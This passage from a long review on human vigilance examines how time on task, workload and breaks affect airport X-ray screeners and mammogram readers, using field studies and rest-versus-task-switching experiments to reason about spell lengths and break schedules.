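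Neither analysis identifies 20 minutes as a turning point, but both models assume a steady decline on the log-odds scale, so they would have smoothed over a sudden drop. The Australian figures may show a faster decline after 20 minutes, but only in one of the two summaries. An airport with enough records could settle the question by estimating the hit rate separately for each five-minute block.

Where screeners worked mattered about as much as how long they had been working. Latscha and colleagues studied screeners who worked sometimes at the checkpoint, amid noise and impatient passengers, and sometimes in a remote room. In the remote room, they found 1.14 percentage points more of the planted items, slightly more than they lost over 20 minutes at an average load. They also spent about 0.6 seconds longer on images in which they missed a planted item. The researchers could not tell whether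 these differences came from the quiet, the absence of passengers or something else, such as the lighting.

The remote room did not slow the decline in hits, however. Airports that have moved their screeners to a quiet room can't assume that detection will hold steady through longer spells. They may be able to tolerate the decline more easily, since their screeners start from a higher level of detection.

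### Faster decisions late in the spell

Screeners in both field studies worked faster as time went on. During the long spells, they made decisions faster and rejected fewer bags, regardless of the load. At the airport that Latscha and colleagues studied, screeners spent less and less time on images in which they missed a planted item, but hardly any less on images in which they found one.

Both teams think dynamic-allocation resource theory (Rubinstein, 2020) best explains the results. Under this theory, people unconsciously conserve mental resources by putting less into each search, so they find fewer targets but make fewer false alarms and work faster. A high load gives them more reason to conserve, which would explain the steeper decline. Boredom explains the results less well, because it should do most harm when few images arrive. Running out of mental resources would explain why a high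 load makes the decline worse, but not why screeners become faster.

Latscha and colleagues say that more research is needed to explain why mainly the misses became faster. Perhaps screeners give up searching sooner late in a session. This would speed up their responses to images where they found nothing, but not to those where they saw a knife, if they respond as soon as they see one.

A supervisor might use faster decisions as an early warning, since many screening systems record decision times and nearly every bag provides one, whereas planted items are scarce. If decisions speed up late in a spell, that is a reason to check how many planted items the screener caught in those minutes. Only a fall in hits would justify shorter spells, because screeners in the laboratory experiment also became faster over the hour without any loss of discriminability. Some of the extra speed is also welcome,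 since passengers wait less and fewer of them have their bags searched by hand.

### Why voluntary spells are a poor guide to fixed ones

In the trial of long spells, participants were free to leave when they tired. A rota that requires everyone to stay for 40 minutes would keep some people at the screen who would otherwise have left, and their hits might fall further than any of these figures suggest.

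At the end of the trial, 15 of the screeners answered questions about the length of their spells. On average, they found it hard to continue after 39 minutes and thought 32 minutes would be best, with a standard deviation of 9 to 10 minutes for both answers. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, about one screener in six finds it hard to continue by 30 minutes, and about half do by 40 minutes. Fifteen people are too few for precise estimates, but a fixed spell of 40 minutes would be too long for many of them.

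Unlike the people who worked for an unbroken hour in the laboratory, screeners who worked long spells reported no more distress than colleagues who kept to 20 minutes, and they felt more engaged. Buser and colleagues think being free to stop may have helped, but they also suggest that the remote room offered a rest from the checkpoint, or that people with long spells were more aware of contributing to research.

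Letting screeners stop when they chose does not seem to have protected detection at the busiest times. In the 129 spells that screeners ended by choice, the researchers found no sign that people stopped sooner under a high load. People tended to carry on longer, though the trend was not significant (p = 0.059). They may not have wanted to leave a long queue to a colleague, or they may not have noticed that they were missing more. A supervisor therefore can't count on reviewers to ask for relief when a busy spell has gone on too long.

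### Working out the limit

The cost of longer spells is the fall in the average hit rate, which is smaller than the fall by the last minute. Suppose hits decline by r percentage points a minute and every break restores them completely. Over a spell of T minutes, the average hit rate is then rT/2 points below where it started. Lengthening each spell from T₁ to T₂ minutes costs

r(T₂ − T₁) / 2

percentage points. With a decline of 0.05 points a minute, going from 20 to 40 minutes costs half a point, or one extra miss for every 200 targets.

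The table applies this to the airport studies. For Meuter and Lacherez, it uses the larger of the two reported declines. It compares the average for the first 20 minutes with the average for the full 30 because the decline was not steady.

| Source and load | Decline per minute | Cost of going from 20 to 30 minutes | Cost of going from 20 to 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latscha and colleagues, average load | 0.05 points | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |
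| Latscha and colleagues, high load | 0.07 points | 0.35 points | 0.7 points |
| Buser and colleagues, average load | 0.05–0.08 points | 0.25–0.4 points | 0.5–0.8 points |
| Buser and colleagues, high load | 0.16–0.28 points | 0.8–1.4 points | 1.6–2.8 points |
| Meuter and Lacherez, busier half | 0.5 points from minute 20 to 30 | 1.2 points | Unknown |

The estimates based on Latscha and colleagues assume that the decline continues at the same rate after 25 minutes, which nobody has tested at that airport. All the figures are for planted items, which screeners find more easily than real ones.

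Where the law leaves the choice open, 30 minutes seems a reasonable starting limit for people who review still images at their own pace under an ordinary load. The hit rate is less than half a percentage point lower than with a 20-minute limit, and most of the screeners in the survey could comfortably manage 30 minutes. Buser and colleagues would go up to 40 minutes if other airports can repeat their results, first in remote rooms and then at checkpoints. Until then, it would be safer to allow 40 minutes only for volunteers with an ordinary load, at posts where detection of planted items shows no marked decline.

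When the load is high, the limit should go back to 20 minutes. A workable threshold for high load is one standard deviation above the average for the post. The supervisor should measure the load over the current spell, because the busy period will be over by the time she has a daily average. Where an airport pools the images from several lanes, she may instead be able to reduce the load by sending some images to another screener, which avoids a handover. These measures will help most in the spells where screeners miss the most, but they will not greatly change the overall hit rate if only 15 percent of images fall in busy periods, as in the trial of long spells.

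The time limit should also depend on whether reviewers can control their pace. The screeners in the laboratory had up to 12 seconds for each image and those in the trial of long spells had up to 20 seconds, so within those limits they could slow down for a difficult bag. Someone watching live video cannot slow down, and the airport studies give no reason to keep her watching for more than 20 minutes. Even reviewers who officially set their own pace can feel pressed to hurry when they see a queue. Latscha and colleagues cite field research in which screeners worked faster when the queues were long. Reviewers who can see a queue should have the shorter limit, or the supervisor should move them out of sight of it.

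A limit in images per minute for one kind of image will not apply to other kinds. Latscha and colleagues studied flat images taken from several angles, and 3D scans that the screener can rotate may take more work per bag. Neither field study included late-night sessions, so a limit based on them applies only to daytime work.

Differences between screeners are much larger than any effect of time on task. In the trial of long spells, they explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as all the measured conditions combined. A screener one standard deviation below the average would find about 77 percent of the planted items, and one the same distance above it about 92 percent. Some of that 15-point gap may reflect how readily people reject bags rather than how well they recognise threats, but no change of time limit in the table lowers the hit rate by as much as three points.

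The figure of 5.5 describes how much screeners differ in their overall hit rates. Neither field study estimated how fast each person tires, so the figure doesn't justify giving each screener a separate time limit. It is a better argument for careful selection and training, which Latscha and colleagues expect to improve detection more than moving people to a remote room. To allow for individual differences, the rota should let anyone hand over early without having to justify it, but the upper limit should still apply to everyone, including those who say they feel fine.

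## When longer sessions do no harm: evidence from mammogram reading

Mammogram readers, like airport screeners, search still images for rare targets at their own pace, but many work for much longer than 20 minutes at a stretch. Their work also leaves better records, because further tests on the women they recall show which alarms were false, and many missed cancers come to light within a few years. Researchers in England and Norway have used such records to look for a decline in performance during reading sessions, and reached different conclusions.

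### Reading the batch backwards

In the English programme, two people separately examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests, an arrangement called double reading. The readers may be radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Each batch contains images from about 35 women, usually everyone X-rayed on one machine in one day, and both readers normally go through it in the same order. If their attention declines during a batch, both will perform worst on the images at the end.

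Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, proposed the simple remedy of having the second reader start from the other end of the list. If a tired first reader missed a cancer late in the list, the second reader would reach it while fresh and flag it. Because the two readers disagreed, the case would go to a third reader or group, who would have a chance to catch the cancer.

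Two years later, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reported the results for 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned each batch to one of four arrangements: both readers went forwards, both went backwards, only the first went backwards, or only the second did. Because both readers sometimes went backwards, a reader going backwards could not tell which group she was in.

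Reversing the order made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87 percent when they worked in the same order (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points). Recalls and disagreements between readers were also nearly equal in the two groups. Opposite orders brought no benefit among the first and last five women in each batch, where any difference in alertness should have been greatest, or at the 16 centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second. About 13 percent of readings in the opposite-order group did not follow the plan, too few to hide a large benefit.

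The trial is good evidence that having the two readers work in opposite orders doesn't help, but weak evidence that their attention doesn't decline. Suppose each reader misses 10 percent of cancers in the first half of a batch and 20 percent in the second half, and that their misses are independent. If they read in the same order, both miss 1 percent of the cancers in the first half and 4 percent in the second, which averages 2.5 percent. If they read in opposite orders, both miss 2 percent throughout. Reversing the order therefore catches only another 0.5 percent of the cancers, even though each reader's miss rate doubles. At about 10 cancers per 1,000 women, that is one more cancer found per 20,000 women screened. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an increase of one per 2,000.

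For a more direct test, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues followed the trial's first readers through each batch. They found almost the same odds of detecting a cancer at the 40th case as at the first, while the share of women the readers wanted to recall fell from 6.4 to 4.6 percent. But 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes to read, so this result provides little evidence about longer sessions.

### Two hundred women without a break

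Many mammogram readers in England open the next batch as soon as they finish one. For their 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the time stamp on each decision to join these batches into longer sessions, counting any gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions as a break. They analysed the first reader's decisions on 1,069,566 women, with 360 readers in all, and followed each session for up to 200 cases. At the median pace of 36 seconds a case, 200 cases take two hours.

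The table gives their results, including the estimates of cancer detection from the supplement to the paper.

| Cases since the last break | Women the reader would recall | Mean time per case | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds | 7.08 |
| 20th | 4.24% | 64.4 seconds | 7.02 |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds | 6.75 |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds | 6.43 |

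Over a session, readers became faster and recalled fewer women, and cancer detection did not change significantly. The hit rate, which counted as misses the cancers that doctors diagnosed from symptoms within three years of screening, also did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that performance improves over a session, because readers raise fewer false alarms and miss no more cancers.

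The evidence that detection holds steady is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The best estimate in the table is a fall of 9 percent over 200 cases, and the confidence interval for the trend runs from a fall of about 20 percent to a rise of about 3 percent. The estimate also depends on the definition of a break. When the researchers counted gaps of 10 minutes as breaks, estimated detection rose slightly, from 6.79 to 6.98 per 1,000. The study is good evidence against a collapse in detection over two hours, but it cannot rule out a modest decline.

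The fall in recalls is much more certain. In the reversed-order trial, recalls fell whichever direction the list was read in, so the fall was not due to women at the start of each list being more likely to have suspicious mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only sessions above a given length, in case the people who read long sessions were simply faster and recalled fewer women. Recalls still fell over the session for every length they tried.

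They calculate that in a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between 4.66 and 3.24 percent is 28,400 unnecessary recalls. No rota could prevent that many, because every woman's mammogram would have to be read 200th in a session. The percentages are also based on individual readers' recommendations, and some of those women would not have been recalled anyway because the second reader disagreed.

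### Why breaks can be costly

A short break seems to return readers part of the way to the looser criterion they start the day with. After at least eight hours away from reading, readers wanted to recall about 5 percent of women at the start of a session and 3.5 percent by the 200th case. When sessions after any break of 20 minutes or more were included, the figures were 4.7 and 3.2 percent. The false alarm rate over the first 30 cases was 4.7 percent after the long breaks and 4.3 percent when shorter ones were included. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) had already found, at a single English centre, more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten (*Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*).

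Averaging the published estimates over sessions of different lengths gives a rough measure of the downside of more frequent breaks. The table assumes that every break returns the reader to the starting values for breaks of 20 minutes or more, and that rates change steadily between the published points.

| Cases between breaks | Recalls recommended per 1,000 women | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Mean time per case |
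|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42.8 | 7.02 | 67 seconds |
| 100 | 40.1 | 6.92 | 64 seconds |
| 200 | 37.4 | 6.75 | 61 seconds |

If readers took a break after every 40 cases instead of every 200, they would recommend about 5.4 more recalls per 1,000 women and spend about 9 percent longer reading, not counting the breaks. They might also find 0.27 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 20 extra recalls, whereas the first readers in this study found about one for every six women they wanted to recall. The increase in cancers found is very uncertain and could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.6 per 1,000. The estimate of 5.4 extra recalls is probably too high for short breaks, because the starting recall rate of 4.66 percent also includes sessions that began after a night's rest.

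Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false alarm in breast screening means anxiety for a healthy woman and more work for the clinic. At an airport it usually means a few minutes searching a bag, so a supervisor there might welcome the looser criterion that follows a break.

### A small loss in Norway

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings of mammograms from 610,104 women by 148 radiologists in Norway, which also uses double reading. Each radiologist scores the mammograms from 1 to 5 for suspicion of cancer. If either gives a score of 2 or more, the case goes to a meeting to decide whether to recall the woman. A false positive in this study is therefore a healthy woman whose case went to the meeting, and she may not have known that it did.

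Between the 10th and the 100th case since their last break, radiologists flagged fewer cancers, down from 4.0 to 3.8 per 1,000 readings, and false positives fell from 54 to 46 per 1,000. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues measured a fall in false positives of 10 per 1,000 over all of the first 100 cases. The hit rate dropped from 88.6 percent at the 10th case to 86.9 percent at the 100th and 82.4 percent at the 300th. Radiologists also read faster, but Backmann and colleagues estimate that the extra speed accounted for only 17 percent of the fall in cancers found.

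Some of the fall in cancers found may have come from the order of the cases. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 in the first three cases of a session, nearly twice the later rate. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or first readers had sometimes told the radiologists about suspicious images, which the radiologists then opened first. The researchers left these three cases out of their main analysis, but cancers were still slightly more common in cases 4 to 16 than later. The uneven distribution of cancers cannot explain the whole decline, because after case 16 the number of known cancers per 1,000 hardly changed, yet the hit rate kept falling, from 87.8 percent in cases 17 to 33 to 83.7 percent after case 66.

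The Norwegian hit rates are also too high, because the researchers counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it. Cancers that both radiologists missed are not in the data. Both normally read in the same order, so if attention does decline during a session, these double misses should be most common near the end, and the true fall in the hit rate would be larger than the published one.

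Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70 cases, based largely on combining the usual reading speed with laboratory research on when vigilance declines. Their own results show no turning point in that range. The estimated hit rate began a slow decline much earlier, and was 87.8 percent at the 50th case, 87.7 percent at the 60th and 87.5 percent at the 70th.

### How one change in criterion fits both countries

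Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers in both countries may have become stricter as they went on. Becoming stricter always reduces false alarms, but how many more cancers a reader misses depends on how strict they were at the start. A reader who recalls women with even the faintest signs of cancer can become a little stricter and miss hardly any more cancers, because nearly all the women they stop recalling are healthy. Readers who already recall only the clearer cases will miss more cancers if they make the same change. In this account, the change did less harm in England because readers there were less strict to begin with.

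The published rates allow a rough check of whether a change of criterion is enough. The table below uses the formulas for discriminability (d′) and criterion (c) from the section on measurement. The English hit rates are estimates, calculated by dividing the cancers found by the 10.1 per 1,000 detected at screening or within three years.

| Country and case | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
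|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, start of session | 70.1% | 4.0% | 2.28 | 0.61 |
| England, 200th case | 63.7% | 2.6% | 2.29 | 0.80 |
| Norway, 10th case | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| Norway, 100th case | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |

In both countries d′ barely changes while c rises, as would happen if only the criterion became stricter. The values of d′ and c can't be compared between the countries because the Norwegian figures leave out cancers that both readers missed. If the evidence for cancer varies more among women with the disease than among those without it, as it seems to for weapons in X-rayed bags, the same figures would imply that discriminability fell slightly in both countries.

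The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the best estimate is that cancers found fell by about 5 percent over the first 100 cases. The fall was statistically significant in the Norwegian study but not in the English one, so the studies may differ mainly in how precise their estimates are. If so, we don't need to assume that English readers started out more willing to flag cases. The false alarm rates do not suggest that they did, although the comparison is imperfect because the Norwegian radiologists were deciding whether to discuss a case, not whether to recall the woman.

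Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticise vigilance research for relying on the detection rate alone. A supervisor in Norway who looked only at that rate might shorten sessions to reduce fatigue, even though the readers' ability to recognise cancer had hardly changed.

Another explanation is that readers' eyes adapt to the images, so ordinary breast tissue may look less suspicious after many similar mammograms. Abbey, Webster and colleagues, in *Sequential reading effects in Dutch screening mammography*, found that readers gave lower suspicion scores and took less time later in a batch, and they consider this consistent with visual adaptation. Abbey's team later studied digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from several X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost*, false positives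 and reading time again changed through the batch, and the team favoured the same explanation.

Adaptation and a stricter criterion are hard to tell apart in such records, since both would make readers faster and less inclined to recall. But the best remedy for the rise in recalls after a break may depend on which is the cause. A few practice images before the real work might help if it is adaptation, while feedback on recall rates might do more if readers have loosened their criterion.

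### Should readers choose when to stop?

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend that screening programmes let readers work through several batches, up to 200 women in a row, and take breaks when they choose. There seems to be no published reply to their paper. Their advice is reasonable because a compulsory break after every batch would probably increase recalls, and nobody has shown that it would help readers find more cancers. But the readers studied were already free to stop, so the evidence supports letting readers choose their breaks more strongly than it supports making anyone read 200 cases.

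Readers who felt tired could stop before their performance suffered, as the airport screeners could in the trial of long spells. Restricting the analysis to long sessions does not solve this problem, because it selects days when a reader felt able to continue. The researchers also applied this restriction only to recalls and speed, not to cancer detection, where a hidden decline would matter most.

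The breaks were also not assigned at random. A gap of 20 minutes in the records might be a rest, a meeting or a clinic with patients, and each could affect the next session differently. A reader who has just seen several women with cancer might recall more women even without a rest. The trial software assigned the order of batches at random, so a similar system could randomly prompt some readers to stop after 40 cases and others after 100. Such a trial would need to be very large to measure the effect on cancer detection, but a much smaller one could measure how much a short rest raises recalls.

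Letting reviewers set their own pace may matter as much as letting them stop when they choose. Mammogram readers can spend several minutes on a difficult case, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this and the readers' wish to reduce illness may protect them from a decline in performance. They also cite evidence that experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an image contains something abnormal, so a shorter search may do little harm to their accuracy. English readers must examine the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year, but a novice who has to search the whole image might lose more accuracy by hurrying.

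Few of these radiologists read mammograms all day. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that in Norway in 2024, reading screening mammograms took up only about 9 percent of the radiologists' working days. People who spend every shift reviewing may become bored or tired in ways that these studies could not detect. Double reading also limits the damage from any one person's lapse. If a single reviewer worked alone and found 5 percent fewer targets, the final result would include 5 percent fewer.

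Other kinds of scan may need shorter sessions. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* is a study of training for a shortened form of breast MRI. Readers' false alarms and hit rate both tended to fall as batches grew to 50 scans, and their overall agreement with the true diagnosis tended to worsen in batches of more than 50. The researchers suggest that MRI may tire readers sooner because each scan contains more images. However, batch size differs from time on task, and people may read differently in training than in a clinic.

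Readers who choose their own session length also need a limit on their working day. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review of research on tired readers, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first reports and the final ones rose from 1 percent earlier in the shift to 2 percent in the last two hours. In another study, of 2.9 million examinations, longer shifts and heavier workloads were associated with more major discrepancies. Both studies concern hours at work rather than cases read since the last break, so they do not contradict the mammogram results. A reader may be able to examine 200 mammograms in a row safely in the morning but not at the end of a ten-hour shift.

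## Choosing between rest and a different task

When a reviewer's monitoring spell ends, the supervisor can let her rest, give her a short pause at her post or move her to another duty. Moving her gets other work done in that time, but this is a real gain only if she comes back able to find as many targets as she would after a rest.

The two main kinds of theory disagree about whether rest or a different task better restores a reviewer's attention. If monitoring uses up mental resources, rest should restore the most and a similar task the least. If attention declines because of boredom, an absorbing task should help at least as much as rest. Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues (2022), in *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, find the same split in everyday language, where some people talk of recharging their batteries and others say they are fed up with a task.

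Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, proposed a third explanation, goal habituation, in which the mind gradually stops keeping the task's goal active. If so, briefly switching to something else should be enough to prevent the decline, because the person then has to take up the goal again.

### Five ways to fill an interruption

*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) compared rest with other tasks by interrupting students who were watching a screen for small black ovals. An oval flashed for a fifth of a second every 1.2 seconds, usually 20 mm to the left or right of a central cross. The students had to press a key when it appeared 25 mm away instead. Telling the two distances apart is hard enough for performance to fall within minutes.

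In the first experiment, 266 students watched ovals for about a minute and three-quarters, were interrupted for the same length of time, and then watched for just under a minute more. During the interruption, one group rested, another watched a stream of letters for a rare O, and the third kept watching the ovals. Helton and Russell measured discriminability with an index called A′, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It rose from 0.915 to 0.931 after a rest, but fell by 0.024 after the letter task and by 0.025 in the group that carried on, so by this measure switching to letters did not help. Switching did help with speed, as responses slowed by 33 milliseconds after the letter task, compared with 70 for students who carried on and 18 for those who rested.

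In the second experiment, 521 students kept watch for three and a half minutes before the interruption, and two more interrupting tasks were added. In the verbal memory task, students saw four capital letters and then judged whether a lower-case letter matched one of them. In the spatial memory task, they saw three dots and then judged whether a circle marked the position of one of them. The table compares performance just before and just after the interruption.

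| Activity during the interruption | Students | Change in A′ | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 130 | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Verbal memory | 96 | +0.024 | 4 ms slower |
| Letter detection | 95 | +0.004 | 25 ms slower |
| Spatial memory | 91 | −0.011 | 18 ms slower |
| More of the same task | 109 | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

Before the interruption, the average A′ across all groups had fallen from 0.900 to 0.865. Rest fully restored it, to 0.913. Switching to the verbal memory task gave about 70 percent of rest's advantage over carrying on, in both A′ and speed. Letter detection gave about half the advantage in A′ and 30 percent in speed, and spatial memory gave about 33 percent in A′ and 43 percent in speed.

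Helton and Russell think the verbal memory task did better than the other two tasks because it shares least with watching for ovals, which needs both sustained attention and a memory for positions. They had predicted that rest would come first, then verbal memory, then the other two tasks in either order, and continuing to watch for ovals last. The results matched this prediction on both measures. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders fit it, so the chance of a match by luck was 1.7 percent for each measure.

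The successful prediction is less impressive than it sounds, because both families of theory would put carrying on last and many people would guess that rest comes first. With those two places fixed, the three remaining tasks have six possible orders, and verbal memory leads in two of them, so the part of the prediction about shared resources had a one in three chance of coming true by luck. Two of the differences were also about the same size as their margins of error, based on the published confidence intervals. Verbal memory beat spatial memory by 0.035 in A′ (margin of about 0.035), and rest beat verbal memory by 0.029 (margin of about 0.031).

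The experiments are good evidence that a rest is better than carrying on. They also suggest that a task using the same kind of memory restores performance less, but Helton and Russell acknowledge that the tasks may have differed in difficulty as well as in kind. They cite some supporting experiments in which people did two things at once. In one, by Caggiano and Parasuraman, people got worse over time at watching for visual targets when they also had to remember positions, but not when they had to remember words or letters. Those results are more relevant to giving a reviewer a second job during her spell than to choosing what she should do after it.

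Boredom is a poor explanation for the advantage of rest. The resting students saw only an occasional message showing the time left, while the memory tasks presented new material on every trial. Helton and Russell concede that the resting students might have relieved the monotony by daydreaming, but they did not ask the students whether they had.

The countdown message was there because a person on a break of unknown length can end up watching for the task to restart instead of resting. Schumann and colleagues also do not count watchful waiting as rest. A supervisor should therefore give a resting reviewer a fixed time to return, and should not keep her on call for the post she has just left.

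### A harder task that helped as much as rest

Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2017), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, got a result that fits boredom better as an explanation. Their volunteers also did a visual task that involved judging positions, in three groups of a little over 50 people. One group worked straight through, another rested in the middle, and the third switched for a while to a demanding visuospatial task. Both the rest and the switch reduced the slowing of responses. Other volunteers, asked to rate the two tasks, found the interrupting task more effortful and frustrating than the main one, but they were more bored and their minds wandered more during the main task.

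A strict resource account predicts that a harder task using the same senses would make performance worse, but here it made people faster. The three groups detected targets equally well, so the experiment gives no evidence that either the task or the rest helped people find more targets. Among the people who rested, those who sped up most also tended weakly to lose the most hits, which suggests that some of the extra speed came from less careful decisions. A supervisor who cares mainly about missed targets should give more weight to Helton and Russell's results for A′.

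The case for a momentary switch is weaker. Ross, Russell and Helton (2014), in *Effects of breaks and goal switches on the vigilance decrement*, had people compare line lengths and added rest breaks, changes of goal or both late in the task. The changes of goal did not slow the decline in discriminability. This counts against goal habituation as the cause of the decline, at least for that task, and against the idea that a quick change of instructions can replace a rest.

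Their result for rest also calls for caution in planning a whole shift. The first break reversed the decline, but the second did not, and a rota depends on the sixth break of the day working about as well as the first. The earlier calculations of the losses from longer airport spells assumed that every break restores the screener completely. If later breaks restore less, short spells have a smaller advantage than calculated, and the decline during any spell late in the shift starts from a lower level of performance.

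### How long a pause has to be

Schumann and colleagues divide breaks into long ones of 30 to 60 minutes, usually for meals, short ones of 3 to 10 minutes, and micro-breaks of less than 3 minutes. They report that even a very brief pause typically improves performance on continuous mental work. Early studies of adding, coding and sorting found that people began to have momentary mental blocks after as little as five minutes of unbroken work. These tests require constant responses, so they mostly measure how quickly people work. The best evidence for monitoring is the experiment described earlier, in which a 30-second pause every five minutes reduced the decline in detections.

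When images are stored in a queue, a short pause has the practical advantage that nobody has to take over. The reviewer can look away for 30 seconds and miss nothing. Pausing that often would take up about 9 percent of her time. With a live feed, nobody would see a target that appeared during the pause, so even a micro-break needs a second person.

Some jobs already contain pauses. Speed and colleagues cite a 1985 review by Craig, who noted that inspectors in the field often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time, even when the whole task lasts hours. An officer at an airport X-ray machine also asks colleagues for advice, marks bags for searching and waits for passengers to clear the end of the belt. These interruptions may be one reason why field studies find less decline than laboratory studies. If so, a remote screening room where images arrive without a gap could remove useful, unplanned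 pauses.

A longer break does not guarantee full recovery. McGarry, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, had 32 people watch a simulated pressure gauge for half an hour and press a key when the needle moved slightly clockwise. They then looked at pictures for nearly six minutes and watched the gauge for another ten. Their discriminability after the break was still lower than in the first ten minutes, and no different from just before the break. It made no difference whether the pictures showed nature or cities.

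The gauge study had no group that worked without a break, so the break may have prevented a further decline. The participants also spent it looking at the same monitor. Other experiments suggest that the length of a break relative to the work before it may matter. Mackworth's observers rested for as long as they had watched, and the students in Helton and Russell's second experiment rested for half as long as they had worked. Both groups recovered fully. The people watching the gauge had a break only a fifth as long as their vigil. Three experiments with different tasks cannot establish a rule, and the 30-second pauses helped even though they were much shorter. However, those pauses came before performance had declined much, whereas a single break after half an hour follows a larger decline.

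The best applied evidence on short breaks comes from a 2006 study of aircraft inspectors by Drury, Green and Lin. *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, by Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, summarises the study, which tested fluorescent penetrant inspection, a method that uses a glowing dye to reveal cracks in metal parts. The researchers varied the length of the task (one hour or two) and whether inspectors had a three-minute break after every 20 minutes. Breaks improved performance only during the day and only in the two-hour task, mainly through fewer false alarms and faster inspection.

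This might disappoint a supervisor, since misses usually matter most. Three minutes off after every 20 also takes up 13 percent of the time, so the inspectors would have to work 15 percent faster between breaks to inspect the same number of parts. The lack of any benefit at night is perhaps the more useful finding. Someone who is short of sleep probably needs more than three minutes away from the bench, and a supervisor should not assume that a rota of short breaks is enough for the night shift.

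Ghylin and colleagues also cite a four-hour inspection study as evidence that breaks prevent a decline. The inspectors set their own pace and chose their own breaks, and their hits and false alarms did not change between the first half and the second. But comparing the two halves cannot separate the effect of the breaks from the effect of self-pacing, or show that the inspectors would have declined without either.

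Very long breaks can also cause problems. Schumann and colleagues describe a restart cost, which is the time people need to get back into a task after a long interruption. They also describe a fairly consistent drop in performance after lunch, which is larger after meals high in calories or carbohydrate. A supervisor should not assume that a reviewer is at her sharpest in the first minutes after a meal break.

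### How long the benefit lasts

The review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* (Terenzi, Ricciardi and Di Nocera, 2022) reports that a break improves attention only for the first half-hour back at work. The claim appears to come from two studies by Tucker and colleagues, whose titles refer to the risk of accidents and injuries. The half-hour may therefore describe how long workers stay safer after a break, and is a rough guide to how long a controller or screener detects more.

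Laboratory research would nevertheless predict a benefit lasting roughly half an hour. If most of the decline in performance happens within the first 30 minutes of monitoring, a reviewer who has just rested will be doing no better half an hour later than if she had not taken a break. Where performance declines slowly and steadily, as it seems to for airport screeners at ordinary loads, the benefit of a break should be smaller but last longer.

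If the benefit of a break lasts half an hour, a reviewer who works for two hours between breaks goes without it for three-quarters of that time. Yet Terenzi and colleagues recommend that air traffic controllers on day shifts take about half an hour's break for every two hours of work. They base this partly on research in which controllers' effort rose and their performance fell after two and a half to three hours. Controllers also plan routes, talk to pilots and constantly make decisions, so a limit that suits them is likely to be too long for someone who only watches for rare events.

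Workers do not always want more frequent breaks. Terenzi and colleagues describe an experiment by Dababneh, Swanson and Shell that compared a break every half-hour with a break every hour. Both schedules helped, but the workers preferred the hourly breaks. People who find a break annoying may skip it or spend it finishing something, so a supervisor should ask the reviewers before choosing a rota with very frequent breaks.

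Taking a break may matter more than what the reviewer does during it. Schumann and colleagues describe a field experiment that compared several types of break and reached this conclusion. Research that Terenzi and colleagues cite found that relaxing or socialising improved people's mood more than work-related activities did. That is a reason not to give reviewers paperwork during breaks, but it doesn't show that they will find more targets afterwards.

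### Cross-training or specialisation

Security officers at US airports typically rotate through all six checkpoint posts. Speed and colleagues report that officers spend 30 minutes at the X-ray machine and then about an hour away from it before their next turn. The security agency wanted to know whether to keep training everyone for every duty or let some officers specialise. The researchers planned their two-hour experiment partly to inform that decision. Their paper describes the methods but gives no results, so arguments for either option need other evidence.

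Cross-training gives officers variety and lets them take breaks from X-ray screening without being idle. It also lets any colleague fill in when an officer is ill or a queue builds up at one post. Some duties, such as searching bags by hand, involve movement, touch and conversation, so on the resource account they should interfere little with recovery. Watching a surveillance monitor would be a worse choice, because it is another search for rare visual targets.

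The main argument against cross-training is that officers get less practice at the hardest task. An officer who spends half an hour at the X-ray in every hour and a half screens images for about 2 hours and 40 minutes in an eight-hour shift, ignoring meals. A specialist who alternated 20 minutes of screening with 10 minutes away from the images, as European rules allow, would screen for 5 hours and 20 minutes. Cross-training also requires about three qualified officers for each X-ray post, compared with one and a half under the European pattern, and the airport must keep them all competent.

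If officers specialise, an airport can also choose the best ones for the X-ray. Suppose it ranked its officers with a test of moderate reliability (0.7) and assigned only the better half to the X-ray. If its officers differed as much as the screeners in the trial of long spells, the average hit rate would rise by roughly four percentage points. The airport would also have to compare false alarms, in case the top scorers find more threats only because they reject more bags.

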